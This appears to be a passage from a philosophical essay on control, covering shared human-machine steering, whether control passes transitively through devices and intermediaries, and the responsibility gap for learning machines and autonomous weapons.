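Integration may not even require the user to expect the device to work. Suppose someone buys a second-hand camera, assumes that the autofocus is broken, tries it anyway and gets a sharp picture. She and the camera interact just as they would if she had been confident in it. Expectation matters more when people have to plan around a device, as in Gentry's example of a satellite navigation system that changes the route during a journey. If the driver expects such changes and the new route still leads to the destination, the driver and the device remain integrated.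 Gentry holds that unexpected changes break the integration, and a surprised driver will indeed find it harder to tell a sensible detour from a mistake.

### One controller or two?

Even if a device meets all three criteria, it may not form a single controller with its user. The difficulty comes from a debate about whether thinking can extend beyond the head. Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man called Otto who relies on a notebook to remember where a museum is, and argued that the notebook is part of his cognitive system. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that Otto's interaction with the notebook does not show that it is part of what does his thinking. They call this confusion of causes with parts the *coupling-constitution fallacy*.

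Gentry considers two ways of applying the objection to control. One is to demand a theory of control before anyone claims that control extends. Shepherd's account provides such a theory. The other is to grant that photographer and camera are both controllers, but ask why they form one control system rather than two that affect each other. Delegation does not settle this question, because it is itself a causal relation.

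Gentry's reply uses an account of constitution from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. When a sculptor carves a piece of marble, gives it a title and exhibits it, a statue comes into existence in the same place. The statue has properties that the marble lacked, and the marble could have existed without the statue. Robert Wilson adapted this account to groups such as corporations, which do not occupy one place as a statue does. He replaced shared location with *agency coincidence*, which two agents have at a given time if they undertake precisely the same actions at that time. When a corporation buys a competitor, the people who carry out the purchase together do what the corporation does, although each does only part of it.

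Gentry then applies Wilson's conditions to the camera. The photographer and the camera could both exist without forming a system, but they are in the right circumstances to form one when the three criteria hold. If the action is "taking focused pictures of a particular subject", the pair and the system do the same thing.

This does not answer the objection. Someone who believes there are two controllers can agree that the pair takes focused pictures, because one chooses the subject and the other focuses on it. Agency coincidence then compares the pair with a further thing, the photographer-camera system, whose existence is the point in dispute. Corporations are a better case for Wilson because there is separate evidence that they exist. A corporation can own a building or owe a debt that none of its members owns or owes.

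The reply would also make too many things count as controllers. Someone who posts a letter reasonably expects it to arrive and delegates its delivery to the postal service, which keeps track of where the letter is going. Gentry's argument seems to imply that the sender and the postal service are a single controller because they get the letter delivered together, but most people would say only that the sender used the post.

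A better argument for a single system is that the two parts correct a shared result. If the photographer sees in the viewfinder that the railing is sharp, he moves the focus point and the camera refocuses on the runner. The error changes what both of them do, so an engineer could reasonably draw one loop around the pair. By the same standard, a thermostat and an owner who set the dial months ago hardly form a system. But the engineer could also draw the photographer and camera as two loops, one inside the other, as Sheridan did for supervisory control. Both drawings describe the same events, and which is better depends on what the engineer wants to explain.

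There are other ways to describe the user's part. Shepherd suggests in a footnote that an agent's physical constitution may include relevant tools, which would make the camera part of the photographer. Kelley assumes that an individual extends no further than their mind and body, and denies that a dog's barking could be its owner's action, however much the owner influences the dog. But Kelley also holds that people can control things through outside mechanisms, including other agents, if they use those mechanisms as means.

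In Kelley's main example, a patient intends to kick his leg, and a doctor who can read minds learns of this and taps his knee to fulfil the intention. Only the doctor controls the kick, because the patient makes no use of the doctor. If the patient had known what the doctor would do and had intended to kick by means of the tap, both would have controlled the kick, though perhaps only the doctor would have controlled its force. Two controllers can therefore control the same movement without forming a third controller.

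Even if Gentry is right that the photographer and camera form one system, this would not show whether the photographer controls the lens. A junior accountant may be one of the people through whom a corporation buys a competitor, but she does not control the purchase.

### When the human and the machine steer together

A photographer and an autofocus camera do different jobs. Some machines instead mix the human's command and the machine's command for the same movement. Roboticists call this policy blending, a formulation that *SAPS* (2026) credits to Dragan and Srinivasa. Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, surveyed 55 shared-control systems, including a powered wheelchair that follows the average of its user's signal and a path planner's. The usual formula is

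*u* = *a*·*h* + (1 − *a*)·*m*

where *h* is the human's input, *m* the machine's, *u* the command that the vehicle follows, and *a* the weight, between 0 and 1, given to the human. Suppose that the inputs are for steering and run from −1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right).

If the human steers fully right and the machine fully left, then *u* = *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1. With equal weights (*a* = 0.5), *u* is 0 and the vehicle goes straight, although neither was steering straight. At *a* = 0.7, *u* is 0.4, so the vehicle turns right, but less than half as sharply as the human is steering.

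At *a* = 0.7, the human controls whether the vehicle turns left or right. If she steers fully right, *u* is 0.7 + 0.3*m*, which lies between 0.4 and 1 whatever the machine does. The machine determines how sharp the turn is within those limits. She can do better if she can see or feel the machine's input and respond to it. To get a chosen value of *u* she needs

*h* = (*u* − 0.3*m*)/0.7

and this stays between −1 and 1 for every possible *m* as long as the chosen value is between −0.4 and 0.4. To go straight while the machine steers fully left, for instance, she holds her input at about 0.43. Over this range of gentle turns she has control in Dennett's sense, and the machine is just one more disturbance for her to counter, like the hill for a cruise control. For a sharper turn she depends on the machine not opposing her too strongly.

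With equal weights, either party can cancel the other's steering by matching it in the opposite direction, and neither can make the vehicle turn if the other does this. Similarly, each of Rescher's two people at the valves of a reservoir can stop the flow but cannot start it alone. Closing a valve is usually safe, however, whereas going straight on at a bend takes the vehicle off the road. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a weight of 0.5 as making the robot and its operator contribute equally. Their inputs do count equally, but the vehicle may still not turn as either of them wants.

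The weight is also a poor measure of control unless one knows how the machine responds to the human. If the machine's input changes by *k* for each unit of change in the human's, the final command changes by *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. At *a* = 0.7, this is 0.7 if the machine ignores her, 0.4 if it does the opposite of what she does, and 1 if it copies her exactly. In that last case, she would get all the steering she asked for even at *a* = 0.1.

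Some researchers treat a minimum weight for the operator as a guarantee of control. In *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system for steering a four-millimetre magnetic robot through a model of branching blood vessels. They cap the machine's weight at 0.9 so that the operator keeps "at least 10% control authority". In the steering example, if an operator with a weight of 0.1 steers fully right while the machine steers fully left, the result is −0.8. Her input can only move the result between −1 and −0.8, so she cannot turn right or even go straight. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps the machine's weight at 0.8 so that the human "always has some control", but in the same conflict the result is still −0.6.

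Such complete conflicts may be rare. In the system that Wang and colleagues built, a neural network sets the weights partly from how hard the operator grips the controls, so she can ask for more authority. In a trial with eight participants, the system reduced collisions by up to 76.6% compared with fixed weights or abrupt switching. The other system gives the machine a high weight only when it is confident about what the user wants. But both systems protect the operator mainly through how they set the weight, and the 10% or 20% adds little.

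A system can instead give the user more weight when she and the machine disagree. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) does this when the user's command differs greatly from the machine's, so that she can break away. This is a better safeguard than a small fixed share of control, because it gives the user more influence when the machine is working against her.

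Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, let users guide a robot arm towards objects and set the weight of the machine's commands with a dial. The system blended only the direction of the user's and the machine's commands, and the arm moved only while the user was moving the joystick. Even with the machine's weight at 1, when the machine alone determined the direction, a user could therefore stop the arm by letting go of the joystick.

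In tests with 24 participants, the researchers set the weights and found that a higher machine weight improved performance but reduced the users' sense of agency, their experience of being in control. That experience does not always match who is in control. Cimolino and Graham describe a device that electrically stimulates the forearm to close the user's hand on a falling ruler faster than the user could alone. The device delays the stimulation to preserve the user's sense of agency, so people can feel that they caught the ruler themselves even though the device closed their hand.

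Blending can also produce results that nobody wants, because the average of two safe paths can be unsafe (Trautman, 2015, *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*). If the human steers left around a pillar while the machine steers right, and their inputs are weighted equally, the vehicle drives into the pillar. Both aimed to avoid it, and either input alone would have done so. The motors received a single command, but no single controller was guiding the vehicle around the pillar, and by Kelley's aim condition nobody controlled the collision.

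Trautman proposes that the machine look for a path that does well on safety, efficiency and agreement with the human at once, so that it can go left around the pillar if the human is going left. Cimolino and Graham describe a wheelchair of this kind, whose planner selects the command that avoids obstacles and that it predicts the user will find most agreeable. Such a wheelchair is less likely to hit the pillar, but its user can steer it only as well as the planner can work out where she wants to go.

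## Whether control passes from the overseer through the subsystem to the process

In a wheelchair with blended control, the user's command and the planner's both reach the motors. The owner of a thermostat only sets the dial and sends nothing to the furnace. The argument that she nevertheless controls the room's temperature has three premises:

1. The overseer controls the subsystem.
2. The subsystem controls the process.
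3. Whenever A controls B and B controls C, A controls C.

If all three premises are true, the overseer controls the process. Premise 3 makes control a *transitive* relation, like "taller than". If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cara, then Ann is taller than Cara. Friendship is not transitive, since Ann may be Ben's friend and Ben may be Cara's even if Ann and Cara have never met.

Gentry asserts the first two premises about a photographer with an autofocus camera. The photographer wants the autofocus on and switches it on, so he "controls the autofocus subsystem which, in turn, controls the lenses". Whether he also controls the lenses depends on premise 3.

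### A switch with two positions and a lamp with a hundred levels

Suppose a museum lamp has 100 levels of brightness, and a controller with a light sensor sets the level to suit the daylight. The caretaker can switch the controller on or off but cannot change its program. If "on" and "off" are the controller's normal states, he can put it into whichever he wants, so he controls it. The controller can bring the lamp to any of the 100 levels, so it controls the lamp. But if the caretaker wants level 37 when the program sets level 62, he can only have level 62 or darkness. By Dennett's definition, he does not control the lamp to that extent, so premise 3 is false as a general rule.

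The argument looks sound because "controls the subsystem" can mean two things. Premise 1 is true if the overseer only has to be able to turn the device on and off, but premise 3 is plausible only if he can also decide what the device aims at. The controller's normal states include aiming at level 37 and aiming at level 62, and the caretaker can't choose between them, so one could reasonably say that he doesn't control the controller. But this saves premise 3 only by making premise 1 false. The photographer has more control over his device than the caretaker does, because he also chooses what the autofocus focuses on.

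*A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'* (Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, 2022) distinguishes two similar kinds of control. In its formal model, one agent may control whether another agent controls a fact *p*, or whether the other agent attempts to change *p*. Suppose *p* is "the gate is open", and the gate stays where it is when its motor has no power. Someone who can only cut the power can prevent the gate from moving but cannot make it move. Someone who can tell the motor when to run can make the gate move, provided that the power is on.

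The blogger tsvibt (2022) builds this requirement into a definition of transmission. X transmits control to Z through Y if X controls Z by controlling *how* Y controls Z. A general who gives orders to a commander, who gives orders to privates, meets this definition. Somebody who rewrites code to run faster without changing its results does not, even though they can change any line of the code and the code determines the results.

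Control can also "pass" in the sense of changing hands. Van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge's *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* presents a logic in which agents control yes-or-no variables and can transfer that control to one another. An owner who sets a thermostat doesn't transfer control in this way, because she can still turn the dial afterwards. The thermostat's control of the temperature also doesn't reduce hers, because there is no fixed amount of control to divide. Similarly, as tsvibt points out, when two people throw rocks at a window at the same moment, both cause it to break.

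### Which states the overseer can get

A narrower rule is consistent with the lamp example. The overseer controls the process through the subsystem, with respect to a given state, if the overseer knows how to give a command that produces that state despite the expected disturbances.

Let *F*(*c*, *d*) be the state in which the process settles when the overseer gives command *c* and the disturbance is *d*. A state *s* is within the overseer's range if the overseer can identify a command *c* for which *F*(*c*, *d*) = *s* for every expected *d*. The caretaker has two commands. "Off" gives darkness in any weather, but "on" gives a brightness that depends on the daylight. Darkness is therefore the only lamp state within his range.

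The rule requires one command that works for all expected disturbances. A weaker rule would require only that some command work for each disturbance. A radiator with a plain valve satisfies the weaker rule, since on any given day some valve position will keep the room at 20°C. It fails the stricter rule because the right position for a mild day leaves the room cold in a frost. The person at the valve can still hold the room at 20°C by watching a thermometer and adjusting the valve, but then she runs the feedback loop herself. With a thermostat, a single command is enough, so she can set it and leave the house.

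The last clause of the rule, about knowing how to give the command, is necessary because a command may exist but be useless. *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd, 2021) discusses a case from the philosopher Seth Shabo. Tom wants to pick the winning ticket but doesn't know which one it is. It is up to him whether he picks the ticket on the left, which happens to be the winner, but it does not follow that it is up to him whether he picks the winner.

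An overseer with 100 unlabelled buttons, one for each level of the lamp, is in Tom's position until she learns what each button does by trying it, like the new owner of Dennett's model plane. Shepherd accepts Shabo's point and responds by tying control to what the agent plans to bring about, but does not adopt Shabo's further requirements about what the agent must know.

### How much of a thermostat's dial works

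A heating thermostat might have 11 settings, one for each whole degree from 15 to 25°C. Suppose the heater can hold the room at most 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature, and nothing else warms or cools the room. When it is 0°C outside, each setting from 15 to 20 produces the temperature on the dial, but at any setting from 21 to 25 the heater runs continuously and the room stays at 20°C. The owner can choose any of the 11 settings, but only six give her the temperature she asks for.

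The number changes with the weather:

| Outdoor temperature | Settings that give the temperature on the dial | Number |
|---|---|---|
| −10°C | none | 0 |
| −5°C | 15 | 1 |
| 0°C | 15 to 20 | 6 |
| 5°C | 15 to 25 | 11 |
| 18°C | 18 to 25 | 8 |

At 18°C outdoors, the heater cannot cool the room to 15°C, so the limit is at the low end of the dial. An owner who leaves the thermostat alone from winter to early summer, as the outdoor temperature varies between 0 and 18°C, can rely only on the settings 18, 19 and 20. If she turns the dial as the weather changes, she can have 15°C in the winter and 25°C in the spring. How much control she has therefore depends on which disturbances one expects and how often she intends to adjust the dial.

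The thermostat cannot hold the room at 23°C on a freezing day either, so its control is as limited as the owner's. But the owner's range can also be smaller than the thermostat's. If a landlord has locked the dial to the range 18 to 22, the owner can get only three temperatures on the freezing day, although the thermostat could hold six. Her control may also be coarser, which is one way Kearns allows control to vary in degree. A thermostat might hold a temperature to a tenth of a degree while its dial offers only whole degrees. The owner can't do better than the thermostat if she acts only through it, but she may otherwise be able to open a window or light a fire.

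### Reliability, and controlling something indirectly

Commands are also sometimes received or carried out incorrectly. Suppose the owner sets the thermostat from her phone. The thermostat receives the right setting 95% of the time, and 95% of the time the heating brings the room to the setting the thermostat received. If the two links fail independently, both work about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). Otherwise, the figure lies between 90%, if the failures never coincide, and 95%, if they always do.

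Premise 3 can therefore fail even if every state of the process has its own command. If a person must succeed 95% of the time to count as controlling something, each of the two links meets that standard but the whole chain does not. Longer chains succeed less often. If each link works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of five links works about 77% of the time, and a chain of fourteen works less than half the time.

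Checking the result can make up for this loss. Suppose the owner looks at a thermometer an hour later and sends the setting again if the room is at the wrong temperature. If the second attempt is independent of the first and equally likely to work, both fail about 1% of the time (0.0975 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.01). With this check, the two-link chain is more reliable than either link alone without a check. But sending the command again does not help if it failed because the heater is broken.

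Shepherd's discussion of direct and indirect control shows that how much control a person has is a separate question from whether that control passes through several links. Shepherd adopts a condition from Alfred Mele, another philosopher of action, that someone with direct control of a thing does not control it only by controlling something else. By this condition, the thermostat's owner controls the temperature indirectly, if at all. Direct control need not be complete. In Mele's example, Sol has to press one of two keys, each with a randomizer inside that sometimes stops it from going all the way down. Sol has direct control in pressing a key, but never complete control over whether it goes down fully.

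Shepherd's own definition of indirect control applies to *voluntary* control, which requires that nothing compels the person or prevents them from forming the relevant plan. To exercise indirect voluntary control over X, the person must:

- possess voluntary control over X across a comprehensive set of circumstances;
- exercise enough of it in bringing X about;
- bring X about by controlling something else that does not include X.

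The first two conditions concern the person's control over X itself, and the third adds only that they exercise it through something else. On this definition, showing that the owner controls the thermostat and that the thermostat controls the temperature does not establish that she controls the temperature. Establishing that requires finding out how often the room reaches the temperature she plans for it.

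Shepherd concludes that the distinction between direct and indirect control may matter less than it seems. People tend to fail more often at processes with several steps, but not always. For example, someone who feeds a coal fire by hand acts on the room's temperature through fewer devices than someone with a thermostat, but will probably keep it less steady.

### A similar dispute about causation

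Philosophers have similarly disputed whether causation is transitive. David Lewis held that one event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. He counted the first event in any chain of such dependences as a cause of the last, which makes causation transitive by definition.

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, argues that causation is not transitive, using a case from Michael McDermott. A right-handed terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand. He presses the button with his left hand instead, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, and that press caused the explosion, but few people would say the bite caused the explosion.

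Hitchcock writes the case as two equations. Let *D* be 1 if the dog bites and 0 if it doesn't. Let *P* be 0 if the terrorist does not press the button, 1 if he presses with his right hand and 2 if he presses with his left. Let *E* be 1 if the bomb explodes and 0 if it doesn't. Then

*P* = 1 + *D*, *E* = min(*P*, 1)

Changing *D* changes *P*, and changing *P* from 2 to 0 would change *E*. But *E* is 1 whether *D* is 0 or 1, so *E* does not depend on *D*, even though each equation describes a real dependence. Hitchcock calls this a *failure of composition*.

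The same problem arises with the thermostat's dial on a freezing day, when the heating can't warm the room above 20 °C. If *s* is the setting, *t* the thermostat's target and *T* the room temperature, all in °C, then *t* = *s* and *T* = min(*t*, 20). Turning the dial from 23 to 25 changes the target but not the temperature, even though some other changes in the target would change the temperature.

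The philosopher L. A. Paul replies that McDermott's case has two different middle terms. The bite explains why the button was pressed with the left hand, but the bomb went off because the button was pressed at all, so no single chain connects the bite to the explosion. Hitchcock takes this to be a proposal about how to use causal language, and sees no independent reason to adopt it. A similar proposal is more attractive for control, because people already have to specify the respect in which someone controls a thing. The caretaker controls whether the museum's controller is on, and the controller determines the brightness by the level it selects. Once both respects are stated, nobody would expect the caretaker to control the brightness.

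In *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, Halpern considers a chain in which one event causes a second and the second causes a third, in the sense that each later event would not have happened without the one before. Halpern proves that the first event is a cause of the third if two conditions hold. Every value that the middle variable can take must result from some value of the first variable, and every causal path from the first variable to the third must run through the middle one.

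The dog fails the first condition, because nothing it does in the model stops the terrorist from pressing the button. The caretaker fails it too, because he cannot make the controller aim at level 37.

Halpern illustrates the need for the second condition with body temperature. Hot weather briefly warms the body, which triggers cooling responses that return its temperature to normal. Nobody would say that the hot weather caused the normal temperature. The weather affects body temperature by two paths, one warming and one cooling, and their effects cancel.

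The same thing can happen with control. Suppose that a room needs 3 kilowatts of heat to stay at 20°C and that its thermostat adjusts the furnace smoothly. A guest plugs in an electric heater with a dial from 0 to 3 kilowatts. For each kilowatt she adds, the thermostat reduces the furnace's output by a kilowatt, so she can set the furnace to any output in that range. The furnace's output affects the temperature, but the room stays at 20°C whatever she does, because her heater also warms the room directly. She therefore controls the furnace's output but not the temperature. Tsvibt describes a similar case with a window air conditioner and a thermostat set to 90°F, in which the air conditioner makes the furnace work harder but barely changes the temperature.

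Halpern's models exclude feedback, so they do not describe the thermostat's moment-by-moment switching. They can still describe the relation between the dial, the target and the temperature at which the room settles. For that relation, premise 3 is safe when the two conditions hold, that is, when the overseer can give the subsystem every target it is able to have and affects the process only by setting the target.

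Control could fail to be transitive even if causation always is, so the dispute about causation need not be settled first. *Causes and Explanations* reports that Ned Hall distinguishes two concepts of causation: a transitive one, in which a cause helps to *produce* its effect, and a non-transitive one, in which the effect *depends* on the cause. The caretaker who switched on the controller is a cause of brightness level 62 in the first sense, because he helped to produce it, but he could not have had level 37 instead.

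Intuition is also unreliable here. Halpern suspects that people expect causation to be transitive because most everyday causal chains are, though his evidence is introspection and an informal poll of colleagues. *Mediators or Alternative explanations* (Nagel and Stephan, 2015) reports that people's intuitions about such chains varied widely from case to case in earlier research.

### Intermediaries that choose for themselves

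Unlike a thermostat, a soldier can refuse an instruction. If the intermediary decides for itself, the overseer can arguably only influence what happens next.

Sartor and Lorini (2021), in *The ethics of controllability as influenceability*, treat influence as a possible means of control. They use a logic of "seeing to it that", in which an agent sees to something if the agent's choice guarantees it, whatever anyone else does. Few people can guarantee another person's action in this way. In earlier work on social influence, Lorini and Sartor therefore consider what the other person will do if she chooses rationally. In the 2021 paper, they ask when such influence amounts to control over whether good or bad outcomes occur, and they apply the answer to artificial agents as well as people.

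Suppose a driver always goes home by the quickest open route, and a traffic manager can close either of two bridges. Closing one bridge does not guarantee that she crosses the other, since she could stay at work, but she will cross it if she chooses as she normally does. The manager therefore controls which bridge she uses, although she makes a choice each time. He doesn't control whether she drives to the harbour, because closing a bridge won't make her want to go there.

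Some philosophers of action hold that another agent's choice can break the connection between a person's intention and what happens. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who can read a man's intentions from his brain and who decides, on one occasion, to produce exactly the movements the man intends. John Bishop called a route from intention to movement *heteromesial* if it runs through a second agent's intentional actions. In Bishop's view, how the man's body moves is wholly up to the neurophysiologist, even if the neurophysiologist has a general policy of carrying out the man's intentions.

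Buckareff (2025) develops this view in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. On Buckareff's account, exercising agency means guiding a process to its end with one's own powers. If a second agent takes over the guidance, it becomes a different process. The two agents' intentions need not match. For example, Maria intends to give money to Oxfam, while Mary, a neuroscientist, intends that Maria will give to some famine relief organization and acts on Maria's brain to ensure it. Buckareff denies that the donation is an exercise of Maria's agency.

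Myles Brand holds that acting through an intermediary always undermines a person's control, but Bishop allows exceptions, and Buckareff describes two. In the first, a man with brain damage has a reliable prosthetic that lets him make decisions. The prosthetic doesn't undermine his control, because it has no intentions of its own and does a job that part of his brain used to do. In the second, the man has helpers who have pledged always to further his goals, whatever they themselves want. Buckareff treats these helpers like the prosthetic, and says that they and the man share responsibility for the decision.

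This debate concerns whether a movement or a decision is a person's own action. An overseer does not usually claim that the subsystem's movements are her actions, so she can accept everything Bishop says about Peacocke's case and still claim to control the outcome. Bishop writes that the arrangement gives the first agent "at best, only indirect control" over his movements, and the overseer claims no more than indirect control.

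By the restricted rule, Peacocke's man lacks control for the simpler reason that the neurophysiologist decided to help on that occasion and might have decided otherwise. If the neurophysiologist had pledged to help and always kept the pledge, the man's intentions would produce the right movements as regularly as a thermostat's dial produces the right temperature. Bishop can reply that the neurophysiologist could still break the pledge. That gives the neurophysiologist a veto, like one of the two people at the valves of Rescher's reservoir, so the man doesn't have full control, but it does not show that the man has none.

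Manipulating a human intermediary may give the overseer more control over them. In an example from Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason more selfishly, knowing that he will then decide to murder Ms. White. Pereboom thinks that Plum acts intentionally but not freely, while Buckareff denies that he even acts intentionally. They agree that the neuroscientists ensure the decision, and if Plum can be relied on to carry it out, the neuroscientists control whether White dies. Threats can work in a similar way. Shepherd describes a man with a gun who tells somebody in an alley to hand over their money. The victim controls whether the money changes hands, though not voluntarily. If people nearly always hand it over, the gunman also controls whether it changes hands.

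A soldier is harder to classify. Tsvibt counts a general's orders to a commander and his privates as transmission, but does not count a request to a free person as "cybernetic control", in which one party sets the standard that a generally weaker party applies. A soldier can refuse an order, as a free person can refuse a request, but faces punishment for refusing.

The general's control depends largely on what the soldier is free to choose. If the soldier chooses only how to carry out an order to hold a bridge, he increases the general's control, because he can respond to attacks the general did not foresee. If he also chooses which orders to obey, he reduces the range of results the general can get, as a weak heater reduces the number of useful settings on a dial. An average rate of obedience can conceal this. If a soldier has obeyed 95 orders out of 100, and the five he refused were all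 orders to fire on civilians, the general has reliable control over what the soldier does in ordinary operations but none over whether he fires on civilians, so the 95% rate does not describe the general's control in either case.

Unlike heaters, soldiers also respond to the reasons behind an order. A soldier who has held many bridges may leave one if he learns that the general wants it held to trap refugees. The general would then have less control over this bridge than his past success suggests.

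AI agents can combine both kinds of choice. Buckareff imagines a surgeon implanting a device in someone's brain that carries out the person's intentions only when they agree with the surgeon's. In his view, the device undermines the person's agency just as the surgeon would, because it implements the surgeon's intentions by proxy. A coding agent is similar in structure if it follows a user's instructions only where they fit its maker's rules. But the user is not trying to move her own body, and she may have knowingly accepted the rules. She can control the code within the range of requests that the agent will carry out, while the agent's maker can veto the rest. That range is the same whether the agent really chooses or only follows its training.

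Whether control passes from the overseer to the process becomes less clear when agents delegate to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers chains in which a user instructs a personal assistant, which delegates to a second agent, which delegates to a third, and so on. It may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect the user to audit the agents at the far end. The paper proposes predefined stopping points, called "liability firebreaks", at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the human for renewed authority.

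If the agent accepts liability, it is clear who answers for a failure, but the user has no more control over what happens. If the agent halts instead, she can check the state of the work and give a new instruction, as the thermostat's owner checks the thermometer and sends the setting again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also calls for a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. This record lets people trace a mistake afterwards, but it adds to the user's control only if she reads it while she can still change the result.

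## Controlling a risk without controlling each result

When one AI agent delegates to another, the law can make somebody liable for whatever happens further down the chain, including results nobody chose. Moral responsibility is harder to assign, because many philosophers hold that people are responsible only for what they control. If they are right, nobody may be morally responsible for some of the harm that autonomous machines cause.

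### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this problem its name. Matthias thinks an operating manual transfers control of a machine from the manufacturer to the operator, because the operator learns from it what the machine will do. Someone who burns a house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. This division does not work for machines that keep learning after delivery. In one example, an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters in use. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that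 nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for what it does.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander's orders do not determine what the weapon does. The weapon cannot bear responsibility, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

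One reply is that the commander accepted a risk, as an artillery officer accepts that a shell may land off target. Sparrow accepts this reply for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for weapons that choose their own targets. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, yet in Sparrow's view the people who send the child do not control him. This conclusion seems hasty, because adding a second chooser does not always remove the first one's control, as the case of the traffic manager and the two bridges showed.

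The premise that responsibility requires control also appears in engineering advice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends matching a person's responsibility to their ability and authority to control an outcome. It counts people as lacking control if they had no authority to halt an agent's action, or lacked the information, tools or time to do so. Philosophers disagree about what follows from the premise. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate between fatalists, who think nothing can close the responsibility gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it.

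### Robust tracking control

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but denies that the commander has none. The reply depends on a definition that Himmelreich calls *robust tracking control*. A person has control over whether an outcome occurs if:

- there is an order the person can give;
- if the person gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
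- if the person did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

An "order" can be any instruction the machine can process, so turning a thermostat's dial would count. The second clause resembles the restricted rule for chains of control, which requires one command that works despite the expected disturbances. The third clause excludes people who want only what would happen anyway. It also means that raising an outcome's probability is not enough to control it. No clause requires the person to intend the outcome, so people can control outcomes they did not want.

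Himmelreich offers the definition only as a sufficient condition for control, so someone who fails it may still have control. For instance, if a second commander would have ordered the same attack, the first fails the third clause, but it would be odd to conclude that the first had no control. Himmelreich sets such cases aside by assuming that no two commanders are in charge of the same thing.

In a case called Command 1, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb an enemy compound at a specific time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, it would bomb the compound in all similar situations in which the commander gave the order, and it would not do so without the order. The commander therefore controls whether the weapon bombs the compound, so an overseer can control some of what an autonomous weapon does.

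Command 2 is closer to Sparrow's case. The commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, and has no contact with it during the mission. It finds a target, judges it legitimate and attacks. In this case the judgement is correct. Himmelreich distinguishes two outcomes:

- *Outcome A*: the commander deploys the weapon and it bombs this particular target.
- *Outcome B*: the commander deploys the weapon and it bombs some target or none.

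A is a *particular outcome*. B is a more general outcome, which Himmelreich calls *probabilistic*, and A is one of the many ways B can happen. The commander does not satisfy the second clause for A, because in some similar situations the weapon would have found a different target or none. But B occurs whenever the commander gives the order, and only then, so the commander controls B.

Himmelreich infers from the definition that the commander does not control A. Strictly, this does not follow, because the definition gives only a sufficient condition for control, and the commander could fail to meet it and still control A. But Matthias and Sparrow already believe that the commander lacks control over A, so Himmelreich can grant them this without proof.

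### Three claims that cannot all be true

If the commander controls only B, and responsibility requires control, then the commander is not responsible for the bombing of this particular target. Many people would find that hard to accept. Himmelreich sets out the difficulty as three claims, at least one of which must be false:

1. Outcome A is outside the commander's control.
2. People are responsible only for what they control.
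3. The commander is responsible for outcome A.

Philosophers have rejected each of these claims. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza define control less strictly than Himmelreich does. Under their definition, the commander could control A, which would make the first claim false.

Three groups reject the second claim. Believers in moral luck think people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Others think people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgements and attitudes, whether or not they control it. Tracing theorists think people can be responsible for something they didn't control if it can be traced back to something they did. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) gives the example of someone too drunk to control what he does, who may be to blame for a mishap because he could have prevented it while sober.

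Himmelreich rejects the third claim and uses a case called Random Killing to make the rejection more plausible. A killer has two people at his mercy and a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. He operates it, and one of them dies. He controlled whether one of them would die, but not which one. He is plainly responsible, but Himmelreich argues that this intuition does not settle exactly *what* he is responsible for. His control over whether one of them died can explain why others may blame him. In the same way, the commander can be responsible for taking a risk with people's lives.

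The killer wanted somebody to die, whereas Sparrow's commander wanted the weapon to attack only legitimate targets. In another case, Failed Rescue, a mountain rescue commander orders rangers to attempt a dangerous rescue of an injured climber, who will otherwise die. The attempt fails, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander wanted neither death but, according to Himmelreich, still has to answer for the decision to take the risk, meaning that others may ask for the commander's reasons and perhaps for an apology. Blame would also be appropriate if the decision was negligent or reckless.

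A critic could accept all this and still argue that the commander did not know enough to be responsible. Himmelreich replies that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes mistake its targets, and that armies test weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, is less confident. Commanders train their soldiers, but other people largely determine how a learning weapon behaves, so it would be hard to establish how much a commander should have known about it.

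### Does the commander control more than the deployment?

Outcome B occurs exactly when the commander deploys the weapon, because a deployed weapon is certain to bomb either some target or none. Matthias and Sparrow can both accept that the commander controls whether B occurs.

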